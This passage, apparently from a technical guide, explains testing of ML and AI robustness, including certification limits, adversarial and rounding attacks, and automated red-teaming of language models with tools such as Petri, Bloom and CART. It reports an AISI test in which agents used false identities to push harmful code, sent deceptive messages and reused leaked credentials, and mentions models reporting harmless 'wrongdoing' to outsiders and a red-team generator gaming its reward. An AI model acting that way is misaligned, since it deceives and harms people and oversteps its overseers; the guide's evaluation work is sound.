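Training a network to resist one kind of change can make it less robust to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang et al., 2019) found that training against elastic warping sometimes had this effect. The paper recommends testing a wide range of sizes as well as types of change. In one example, a network trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist slight warping well but failed when the warping was stronger.

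Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to small ℓ∞ noise unavoidably conflicts with robustness to shifts in one simple task. Each input is a grid with one highly informative value and many weakly informative ones. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction can move the informative value to any of 49 positions. A model that relies on this value can withstand small noise, but a shift can hide the value among the others. Ignoring those 49 positions protects a model from shifts but forces it to rely on the weak values, which small noise can overwhelm. Real pictures may not have this structure, so the proof does not rule out a network that is robust to both noise and shifts on them.

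### Certified answers that are wrong

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which can be identified because the test set is labelled, but inputs in actual use come without labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people therefore misread certificates. The certified radius bounds only the distance to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to a different class, though papers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the classifier is already wrong, the nearest input assigned to a different class may be one it classifies correctly.

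For example, suppose that a classifier labels negative numbers A and positive numbers B, and that these labels are correct for unaltered inputs. An attacker adds 1 to the input −0.3, but a human observer would still assign it to class A. The classifier wrongly labels the result, 0.7, as B. Its certified radius is 0.7, more than double the original input's radius of 0.3. The certificate is still true, because no change smaller than 0.7 to the altered input will change the label.

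In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) deliberately produced valid certificates for wrong classifications, which they called spoofed certificates. They altered pictures with smooth changes that were larger than the certified radius but left the pictures looking natural. The classifier then gave the altered pictures the wrong class and certified it.

A large radius is therefore not evidence that an input is unaltered. Adversarial examples may have smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary between classes, but Cullen and colleagues stress that this is a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. They also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who learns that an input has a radius of 0.5 knows that every smaller change will fail and can start by trying larger ones. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access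 to the model.

Mangal and colleagues prove a result that at first seems to contradict this. If a received input has a certificate of radius ε and the attacker can change inputs by at most ε, the received input is not an adversarial example. Because distance is the same in both directions, the original input must lie within ε of the received one. The certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same class to every input within that distance, including the original.

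The two papers differ in what they assume about the attacker. In the example, the attacker moved the input by 1 and the certificate covered only 0.7, so the theorem does not apply. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer cannot change if the attacker's limit is known. But an operator can rarely enforce such a limit on people who send pictures or text to a system. Even when the limit holds, the theorem only guarantees the same answer as for the original input, and the classifier may have got that input wrong without any attack.

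### Certificates on a test set and certificates in use

A supplier can certify a test set once, before release, or run a certification check on every input the system receives. Most published figures come from certifying a test set. They estimate how often the classifier will be both correct and stable on future inputs, but do not certify any particular future input.

Mangal and colleagues state what a test-set figure guarantees. Let V be the probability that an unaltered input, drawn from the same distribution as the test set, gets a correct and certified answer. The classifier's accuracy is at least V under any attack that changes inputs by at most ε. This holds if the correct label never changes within ε of an unaltered input, which requires unaltered inputs with different correct labels to be at least 2ε apart. An assessor can look for violations by measuring distances between differently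 labelled test inputs.

The test set is only a sample, so the measured share can be higher than V. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a lower limit on V with error probability α:

V ≥ measured share − √(ln(1/α) / 2n),

where n is the number of test inputs. For α = 0.05, the deduction is 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 inputs and 5.5 points with 500. This assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs in use. If the deployed system meets different inputs, neither the measured share nor the deduction applies to them.

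A system that checks each input during use returns the class F(x) if it can certify x at radius ε, and otherwise abstains. The certificate applies to the actual input, so it remains valid however the distribution of inputs changes. But the share of correct answers can still fall, as in this invented example of a road-sign classifier.

| Per 1,000 pictures | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong | Not certified |
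|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, clear weather | 650 | 30 | 320 |
| In use, fog | 200 | 100 | 700 |

In clear weather, the system gives 680 answers, and 4.4% of them are wrong. In fog, it gives only 300 answers, and a third are wrong, even though every certificate is true. An operator would notice abstentions rise from 32% to 70%, but would need correct labels for some of the pictures to notice the rise in errors.

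Checking each input while the system is in use requires a larger margin than a test-set figure suggests. Suppose an unaltered picture has a certificate of exactly ε. An attacker who moves it by almost ε cannot change its class, but the altered picture may be so close to a boundary that it fails the check and the system abstains. To guarantee an answer, the class must be constant within 2ε of the original, so that it is also constant within ε of any picture the attacker can produce, and the verifier must be able to prove this. An assessor who wants to know how often the system will answer correctly under attack should therefore ask for the certified accuracy at 2ε as well as at ε.

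A method must be fast enough to run while the system is in use. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing and verifiers based on linear relaxation too slow for this and recommend networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which engineers can calculate in advance. That advice suits a camera that takes many pictures a second, but an application that handles a few documents an hour could use a slower check.

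### Rounding errors in the verifier

Proofs about networks assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits, so (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ equals 0, while (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 equals 1. Because the order of additions can change a result, a program may report a radius slightly larger than its proof supports.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) presents an attack that exploits this difference. For a linear classifier, which returns the sign of w·x + b, the exact radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius. It then tries many nearby points, replacing each coordinate with the next larger or smaller number that the computer can represent. It succeeds if one of these points changes the class and is no farther from the original input than the computed radius.

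The measured distance also contains rounding errors, so Jin and colleagues used two tests for success. The ordinary test requires the distance computed by standard software to be within the radius. The strict test requires even an upper limit on the true distance to be within it. If the certificates were sound, every rate in the table would be zero, apart from the small error probability allowed for smoothing. All the digits come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals.

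| Classifier and method of certification | Success, ordinary standard | Success, strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits, exact formula | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, integer programming | 15.83% | Not tested |
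| The same design with positive hidden weights, integer programming | 60.76% | Not tested |
| Smoothed classifier for digits | Up to 21.11% | Not tested |

The strict results prove that some certificates for linear classifiers were false. For the neural networks, some of the successes may come from rounding in the measured distance rather than in the verifier. These particular attacks pose little practical danger because they succeed just inside the edge of the certified region, in one case with an error in the 13th decimal place. They would hardly affect a user who needs protection only to half the certified radius.

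Rounding is a greater danger if someone designs a network to deceive the verifier. Jin and colleagues cite Zombori and colleagues (2020) and Jia and Rinard (2021), who broke certificates with specially crafted networks or inputs. Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of a test picture to create a new input, then found a violation within that input's certified region. An assessor who receives a network from an untrusted supplier should therefore take rounding more seriously than an assessor who trained the network.

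Subtracting a small safety allowance from every radius is not a reliable remedy, because the error depends on the data and on the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which the error reached about 1,000. That is small relative to the certified radii in this example, which were around 10¹⁷, but it shows that no fixed allowance is safe for every classifier.

Jin and colleagues propose rounded interval arithmetic as a remedy. The program replaces each number with an interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation, and reports the lower end of the final radius. If the interval for the radius is 0.41999 to 0.42001, the certificate covers a radius of 0.41999. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to 0% under both standards. They did not repeat the test on neural networks, where intervals can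 widen over many more operations.

The verified network must also use the same arithmetic as the deployed one. Engineers often compress a network by storing its weights with fewer digits, and a proof about the original may not hold for the compressed version. Programming errors are another risk. VNN-COMP exposes some by comparing the results of different verifiers, but Cullen and colleagues note that it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. They suggest a shared, openly audited library for certification, modelled on OpenDP, a similar library for data-privacy software.

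### The case for norm-bounded certificates

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do not have to stay inside a norm ball, but they defend certificates for such balls as a minimal requirement. They argue that a classifier is unsafe for security-critical use if a change too small to notice can alter its answer, however well it handles visible changes such as snow. They add that nobody can give a general definition of similarity between pictures. A second network could judge whether two pictures look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make a certificate that relied on the second worthless.

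This answers the criticism that norm balls are arbitrary, but only by giving up any claim that they are sufficient. Mangal and colleagues also call norm-bounded robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds, partly because certification methods for norm balls can be adapted to rotations and similar changes. The evidence that norm-bounded robustness directly improves other kinds is mixed. Training against ℓ2 attacks raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-UA from 1.6% to 13.9%, but ConvNeXt-V2-large reached 19.2% with no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

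Their second argument is that certification ends the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it. This is correct within the perturbation set if the verifier is sound. But attackers can switch to a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover. Online advertisers, for example, have altered the pixels in their advertisements to evade ad blockers trained on earlier ones. A certificate for small pixel changes would force them to try something else, which might be harder or just as easy.

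Mangal and colleagues also dispute that robustness requires sacrificing accuracy. If differently labelled inputs are at least 2ε apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, and for at least one such classifier, the margin and Lipschitz constant give the exact safe radius at every input. However, the theorem does not show how to find this classifier, and a network may need extra capacity to approximate it. De Palma's certified networks lost accuracy, but they are ReLU networks certified in the ℓ∞ norm, while Lipschitz methods do best in ℓ2, so their results don't rule out closing the accuracy gap with better training.

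For now, the loss of accuracy is worthwhile if small, deliberate changes to inputs are a serious threat and the rest of the system can handle cases where the model abstains. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which better perception models led to stronger safety proofs for whole vehicles. However, a component can meet its specification while the whole system fails.

Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other defences, and call the result "security theater". This is a prediction, since they do not report a study of how operators respond to certificates. Suppliers can easily reduce the risk by stating the norm, radius, test set and abstention rate wherever they advertise a certified accuracy.

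## Running an automated search for failures

A certificate covers only the changes specified in advance, so engineers have to look for other failures by testing. An automated search has five parts: a generator of tests, the system or a simulator of it, a check for failure, a rule for choosing the next test, and a budget. The table gives invented examples for three kinds of search.

| Part | Attack on a picture classifier | Search on a simulated car | Red-teaming of a chatbot |
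|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 | Sets throttle and brake for every five seconds of a drive | A language model writes messages |
| System | The classifier | A simulation of the transmission | The chatbot, with imitation tools |
| Failure test | The label is wrong | The car exceeds a speed limit | A second language model reads the reply |
| Rule for the next test | Move each pixel in the direction that raises the loss | Try settings near those that came closest to the limit | Return to topics that have produced failures |
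| Budget | 100 steps per picture | 1,500 drives | 1,000 messages |

Each part of the search limits what it can find. If the generator only shifts pixel values slightly, the search will never produce a snow-covered stop sign. If the simulator leaves out wet roads, no simulated car will skid on one. Errors in the simulator can also produce failures that no real car would have. The search records only the behaviour that the failure test flags. A rule that returns to promising areas can miss a failure with no near misses around it. Even when the other parts are good, a search with a small budget can miss rare failures. If one random test in 5,000 fails, 1,500 random tests have only a 26% chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance requires about 15,000.

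### Following the gradient

A picture has thousands of input values, so random changes rarely combine into a successful attack. Engineers who have the network's weights can instead compute how to change all the values at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack since 2017, repeats one step:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ))).

The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss L rises as each input value increases, and the sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. The step size is η. If a step leaves the perturbation set, Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside it.

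Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20), and the correct class scores higher than the other class by a margin of 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.28, which is 0.12 here. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03 in total and changes each by 0.02 per step. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂. The first step gives (0.48, 0.22), with a margin of 0.02. The second gives (0.46, 0.24), which is outside the perturbation set, so Π moves it back to (0.47, 0.23). The margin there is −0.03, so the classifier gives the wrong label.

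This example is linear, so every step has the same direction and the attack reaches the worst point in the set. In a real network, the gradient changes from point to point, so PGD can get stuck where every small step raises the margin, even though a larger move would lead to a failure. Attackers therefore restart it from several random points.

Restarts do not help if the gradient is useless. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers but turns a margin of 0.5 into 500. The gradient of the usual loss is then proportional to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which the common 32-bit number format rounds to zero. PGD has no direction to follow, so the attack fails on every picture and the network looks robust when it isn't. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven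 relied on uninformative gradients. With attacks adapted to these seven, they broke six completely and one partly.

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluations would no longer depend on one attack and its settings. It combines four attacks that fail for different reasons. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant. Another searches for the nearest point that the model labels differently. The last uses no gradients and instead changes random square patches of the picture, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

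A picture counts as robust only if all the attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack breaks pictures 1 to 20 of 100 and another breaks pictures 11 to 35. Robust accuracy is 80% under the first attack, 75% under the second, and 65% under both together. Croce and Hein ran a suite of attacks on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than 10%. A fixed suite can still miss weaknesses, especially if designers adjust a defence until the suite stops succeeding, so an assessor should also ask for an attack designed for that defence.

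### Searching simulated control systems

A search for failures in a simulated control system can use ρ, the score for how far a run stayed from violating a temporal-logic requirement. The best public comparison of such searches is the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tools and a set of models that includes an automatic transmission, a line of five cars, a pacemaker and a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. The teams ran each tool ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations each time.

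The tools differ mainly in how they choose the next test. ARIsTEO, which is for simulations that take hours, fits a fast approximation to the slow model, searches the approximation, and checks any failure on the original. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to train a network that picks the inputs during a run. ForeSee works on one part of a requirement at a time, so it doesn't have to compare margins in different units, such as revolutions per minute and miles per hour. Ψ-TaLiRo builds a statistical model of ρ from earlier tests. GLLMPro, new in 2026, gives the language model GPT-5 the requirement, the permitted inputs and the scores so far, and asks it for up to eight new tests at a time.

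The table shows how many of the ten runs found a failure and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful runs. In all three rows, the tools had to use inputs that stay constant over fixed time intervals.

| Requirement | Random search | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
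| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| A condition on the gaps between the five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (33) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |

Random search made 15,000 attempts to break the speed limit in the first row and never succeeded. The zero-failure formula therefore gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.02% of the permitted inputs break it. GPT-5 broke it with its first test in all ten runs, probably because it is easy to infer from the requirement that holding the throttle open and staying off the brake will break the limit. A random generator rarely chooses an extreme value for every stretch of the drive. GPT-5 may also have partly memorized the benchmarks, which have been public for years, and GLLMPro's prompts kept their original signal names.

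The advantage disappears when common sense does not suggest the answer. GLLMPro did worse than random search on the gaps between the cars. ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo did worse than random search in the second row, although Ψ-TaLiRo had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the transmission. Khandait and colleagues declare no overall winner. An engineer can therefore learn more by running two or three different tools, with random search as a baseline, than by giving one tool the whole budget.

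In one benchmark, a recurrent neural network controls a steam condenser, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a run. No tool that reported results found a failure. The competition results can't show whether the controller always meets this requirement or fails too rarely for the tools to detect. One algorithm, Part-X, is designed to estimate the share of inputs that fail. On another requirement for the five cars, its 95% interval for that share was zero to zero. CRLFal and ForeSee each found failures of that requirement in eight of ten runs, so such estimates need checking too.

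Some reported failures were also doubtful. Khandait and colleagues ran the teams' inputs through an independent checker for the models it supported. The checker did not confirm the failures that the tool FalCAuN reported for one requirement on the cars. FalCAuN examines signals only at intervals, so its result can differ from one based on the whole run. The checker also rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because the file format had rounded a throttle value up to the forbidden limit of 61.2 degrees.

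### Finding groups of pictures that a model gets wrong

PGD makes small changes to one picture. Slice discovery instead looks for a slice, a group of ordinary pictures on which a vision model does badly, such as road signs photographed at dusk. The team does not have to name the slice beforehand, so the method can reveal a kind of input they did not think to test.

The search begins with labelled pictures and the model's answers to them. A second network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. A clustering program then groups pictures that have similar embeddings and similar errors. If the embedding network was trained on pictures with captions, it can also turn phrases into comparable embeddings, and a program can describe a cluster with the phrase whose embedding is closest to it. Engineers then collect new pictures that fit the description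 and measure the model's error rate on them.

New pictures are needed because clusters selected for their errors look worse than they are. Suppose a model gets 10% of every kind of picture wrong, and a program sorts 2,000 pictures into 100 clusters of 20. About one cluster will contain six or more errors by chance, an apparent error rate of at least 30%. If someone describes that cluster as "signs behind branches" and collects 200 new pictures of signs behind branches, the error rate will fall back to about 10%. If the model really were worse at signs behind branches, the rate would stay well above 10% on the new pictures.

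To test this approach in *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 cases in which they knew which slice a model handled badly, then checked whether a discovery method could recover it. Their method, Domino, identified the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35% of settings. Clustering can miss a slice if the embedding doesn't separate its pictures from the others, and it can't reveal a weakness on pictures that the team never collected.

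### Language models that test language models

For a chatbot, the generator has to write text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier trained to detect offensive language to check the replies. The search found tens of thousands of offensive replies. When they gave the question-writing model other instructions, they also found replies that leaked private training data or gave out real people's phone numbers as the chatbot's own.

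They also trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each offensive reply from the chatbot. In one setting, about 40% of its questions drew offensive replies, but more than three-quarters of them contained the word "invisible", because it had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The reward depended only on whether the reply was offensive, so it did not encourage varied questions.

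Later methods also reward variety. A simple version adds a novelty score, such as 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier success, to the failure score. A near copy with a failure score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.95 in total, while a new kind of question with a failure score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 1.3. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) instead keeps a grid with one axis for the kind of harm and another for the style of attack. It stores the most effective prompt found for each cell and mutates stored prompts to fill or improve other cells. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, trains "investigator agents" to write prompts that bring out a stated behaviour, and repeated rounds of training push the agents towards strategies they have not yet used.

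Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, require their search to find varied failures. The search maximises the total severity of its findings, but the prompts must differ by a minimum amount and produce failures in a minimum share of the threat categories. With six categories, 40 variants of one trick cover only one sixth of them. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, their search found 47 vulnerabilities. With the same number of queries, human experts found 12, fixed templates 18 and an earlier automated method 23.

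Wei and colleagues report that twelve of the attack patterns were new, but they had defined all six threat categories at the start. The search thus found new inputs and new ways to cause failures that its designers had already named. They report 89% accuracy for the detector that served as the failure test. An assessor needs separate figures for missed failures and false alarms, because misses make a system look safer than it is and false alarms make it look less safe.

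### Agents that plan a whole conversation

Some failures appear only after many turns, or only when a model can use tools. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that tests for such failures. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditing agent, itself a language model, plans a scenario, talks to the target model as its user, and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A language model that serves as the failure test, usually called a judge, then scores the transcript on a list of behaviours.

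Anthropic's pilot covered 14 models and 111 starting instructions. In some transcripts, models that discovered apparent wrongdoing in a fictional company tried to report it to outsiders. In follow-up tests, models sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. People recognised this behaviour as a problem by reading transcripts and varying the scenario, and could not have done so from scores alone.

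Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour and measures how often a target model shows it. One model analyses the description, another generates scenarios, a third runs them with the target, and a judge scores the results. Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours and says the evaluations took only a few days to develop. Bloom can find new situations in which a known behaviour appears, but the user has to specify that behaviour.

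To check the judge, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. These figures measure how closely the judge's ranking of the transcripts matched the researchers', not how often the judge was wrong. If a judge gave every transcript two points more than a person did, the rank correlation would be perfect, but more transcripts would cross any fixed threshold for failure. To get an error rate, an assessor would have to fix the threshold, then count both the failures the judge missed and the transcripts it wrongly flagged.

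### How an adaptive search spends its budget

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a search developed at Microsoft Research in which every result influences later tests. A language model called the challenger writes a test, the target responds, and a judge records whether the target failed and how seriously. Tests cover 12 categories of risk, such as hallucination, excessive refusal and agents that take more permissions than they need. The challenger may start from a case in an existing benchmark, and it must make each test differ from recent ones, for example in language, role or format.

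After trying each category once, the program mostly chooses among them by Thompson sampling. For a category with f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

which describes how high the failure rate might be, given the results so far. The category with the highest draw gets the next test. Suppose that category A has 1 failure in 10 tests and category B has 4 in 10. The averages of their distributions are about 17% and 42%, and B wins about 93% of the draws. A still gets the other 7%, so an unlucky start does not exclude it for good.

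In one run of 99 rounds, the first failure came in round 13, after 12 rounds that covered all the categories. The program spent 58 of the remaining 87 rounds on the two weakest categories. On tests with tools, replaying the benchmark cases found almost no failures, while the adaptive search found many for every target with results to compare. The tools were imitations that recorded each call without touching a real network or mailbox.

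When the search started from benchmark cases on harmful requests, it also found many failures that those benchmarks were not meant to test, in which models made false claims about their own identity or refused harmless requests. But Zhang and colleagues had already put both kinds of failure on their list of 12, so the search had again found new inputs that cause known kinds of failure.

Each round takes about three model calls, one per role, so a run of 1,000 rounds needs about 3,000 calls, and the 3,200-round runs with tools need at least 9,600. Zhang and colleagues do not give a price for these calls. The target's measured failure rate depends heavily on which models play the other two roles. The table gives the failure rate of one target, Kimi K2.6, for some of the combinations they tried.

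| Challenger | Judge: Claude Opus 4.8 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.3% | 9.7% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 22.0% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | 77.0% | 51.0% |
| None (benchmark cases replayed) | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The target is Kimi K2.6 throughout, yet the numbers differ, so none of them is its general failure rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 74% of the variation across all 49 combinations to the challenger, about 6% to the judge, and the rest to the interaction between the two. They cite the bottom row as evidence that no judge is especially quick to report failures. That evidence is limited, because judges may agree on clear passes and still disagree on the ambiguous replies that an adaptive search produces. With GPT-5.5 as challenger, changing the judge raised the failure rate from 27.7% to 77.0%. Each judge also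 guided its own search, so part of that gap may come from differences in the tests.

To check the judgements directly, Zhang and colleagues had six other language models review 282 cases from a run in which Kimi K2.6 played all three roles. The reviewers agreed with the original pass or fail verdict 98.9% of the time. But no people labelled the cases, so the judge's error rate against human labels is unknown. Language models may also share mistakes that agreement among them cannot reveal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend having a set of human-labelled cases before making absolute claims about safety.

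### The UK institute's tests with live internet access

Imitation tools keep a search safe but limit what it can find. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and gave the agents access to the real internet. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It disclosed the incident in August.

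Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately enabled the agents' internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the agents did not break out of their sandboxes. AISI wanted to measure what the models could do without safeguards, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and tried to influence other AI systems. AISI judged that the most serious attempts had failed, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test.

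AISI said that it had never seen an agent target real people in this way. It discovered the behaviour when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour. Network monitoring thus served as a second, broader test for failures, because the challenge was meant to measure how well agents could solve a security problem, and its score would not have shown whom they contacted along the way.

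The rate of 10 in 122 runs (8.2%) does not estimate how often these models would misbehave for customers, because the filters were off, the task called for hacking, and nearly all the actions came from one of the seven models. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left account credentials online and agents in later runs found and used them. To count runs as separate trials, an evaluator must remove such traces between runs. An evaluator who allows live access also needs someone watching who can stop the run.

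### Signs of a bad search

A search can find many failures that all come from one weakness. In the tests with tools, Zhang and colleagues saw the search use much of its budget on variants of one mechanism, in which an agent accepts a malicious tool. Their challenger receives summaries of only the 12 most recent tests and the five most serious ones, so it can repeat an idea once the earlier test is no longer in those summaries. An assessor should ask for the number of distinct causes as well as the number of failures. One way to estimate the number of causes is to group the transcripts by what went wrong and check whether one repair would remove a whole group.

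Varied tests can still be unrealistic. For example, a search may find that a chatbot fails when a fictional employer makes demands that no real employer would. Such a failure may matter if attackers can reproduce it, but it is little evidence of how the chatbot will behave with ordinary customers. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming often fails to imitate realistic attackers, who target the weakest part of a whole system, whether or not that part is the model. In every research paper they discuss, the AI red team attacked the model but reported no attacks on the surrounding software. A team can check realism by mixing its test conversations with real ones and asking people who know the application to tell them apart. For physical systems, adaptive stress testing favours failures that arise from likely events.

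A search is most misleading when its judge rewards false findings, because the search then looks for more of them. In the Thompson sampling example, suppose all four failures in category B are mistakes by the judge. The program will still choose B about 93% of the time, so it will use most of its budget on tests that confuse the judge.

People can detect this by checking a random sample of the findings. If they confirm 60 of 100, a list of 400 findings contains about 240 real ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 200 to 280. They should sample findings from early and late rounds separately. If they confirm 80% of the early findings but only 30% of the late ones, the search has probably learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and running it longer would mostly add false findings.

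## Judging a search that found little or nothing

When testing finds no failures, either the system rarely fails or the tests were bad at finding failures. Independent random tests are the easiest to interpret, because n tests without a failure put an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/n) on the failure rate, with confidence 1 − α. After 10,000 such tests, the 95% limit is about 3 in 10,000, so a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

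The tests must come from the conditions in which the system will be used. If 5% of customers write in a language that no test used, the system could fail on all their requests and still pass. The tests must also be independent. Suppose a team writes 100 templates and fills in each with 100 different names. If failures depend only on the template, the 10,000 tests count as only 100, and the limit on the failure rate is 3%. The check that identifies failures must catch all of them, because the limit doubles if it catches only half.

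Some evaluators instead report the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval is exactly 0% however few tests were run. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) documents this problem and finds that simple Bayesian intervals perform well. If an evaluator starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the Bayesian limit after n clean tests is 1 − α^(1/(n+1)), almost the same as the usual limit. Unlike the usual limit, with α = 0.05 it gives a 95% probability that the rate is lower, but only if that assumption is reasonable.

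A directed search doesn't support either calculation. Suppose a program tests a chatbot on 100 random conversations, then uses its other 9,900 tests on refund requests because they look likely to reveal failures. If refunds make up 2% of real conversations, the program has run only about 98 tests on the other 98%. Using n = 10,000 in the formula would make the limit about a hundred times too low. A good search that finds nothing may be better evidence than 10,000 random tests, but the formula doesn't account for the quality of the search.

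### Importance sampling

Engineers can correct for a biased choice of tests if they know how likely the program was to choose each one. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in real use and q(x) its probability in testing, and let C(x) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The importance-sampling estimate of the failure rate is

(1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · C(xᵢ), summed over the n tests.

For example, suppose that 1% of drives are in fog, and that a car fails on 2% of those and on no others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 5,000, so 1,000 random drives would probably include no failure. If half of the 1,000 test drives are in fog instead, about 10 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 5,000.

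The estimate is right on average as long as q(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail, but it can vary widely. Suppose the car also fails on 1 in 10,000 clear drives. The 500 clear tests have only a 5% chance of including such a failure, so the estimate will usually be too low. If one occurs, its weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 adds about 1 in 500 to the estimate, far more than the true rate.

Importance sampling is less useful when no test fails, because the estimated failure rate is then zero whatever the true rate. Engineers can still get an upper limit by multiplying the usual limit for random tests by the largest possible weight. In the fog example, 1,000 tests without a failure give a limit of 0.59% instead of 0.30%. The largest weight is never less than 1, so this limit is never lower than the one from the same number of random tests.

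In an early demonstration with learned agents, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a simulated driver and a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright (2018). A typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely for a network to learn which starting conditions were dangerous, so they trained the network on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. To find failures, they repeatedly drew a set of random starting conditions and ran the agent only from the one the network rated most dangerous.

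To estimate the failure rate, they sampled starting conditions in proportion to each one's frequency times the square root of its predicted failure probability. If two conditions are equally common and have predicted probabilities of 4% and 1%, the first gets twice as many tests on average. The table gives the typical number of runs for each method.

| Task | Random tests | Guided tests | Reduction |
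|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Driving: estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The method saves less testing when estimating a failure rate than when finding a single failure, because the estimate requires testing every important kind of failure. The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier versions. If the final agent has a new weakness in situations the network rates as safe, the estimate will usually be too low.

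### Rare outputs from the same prompt

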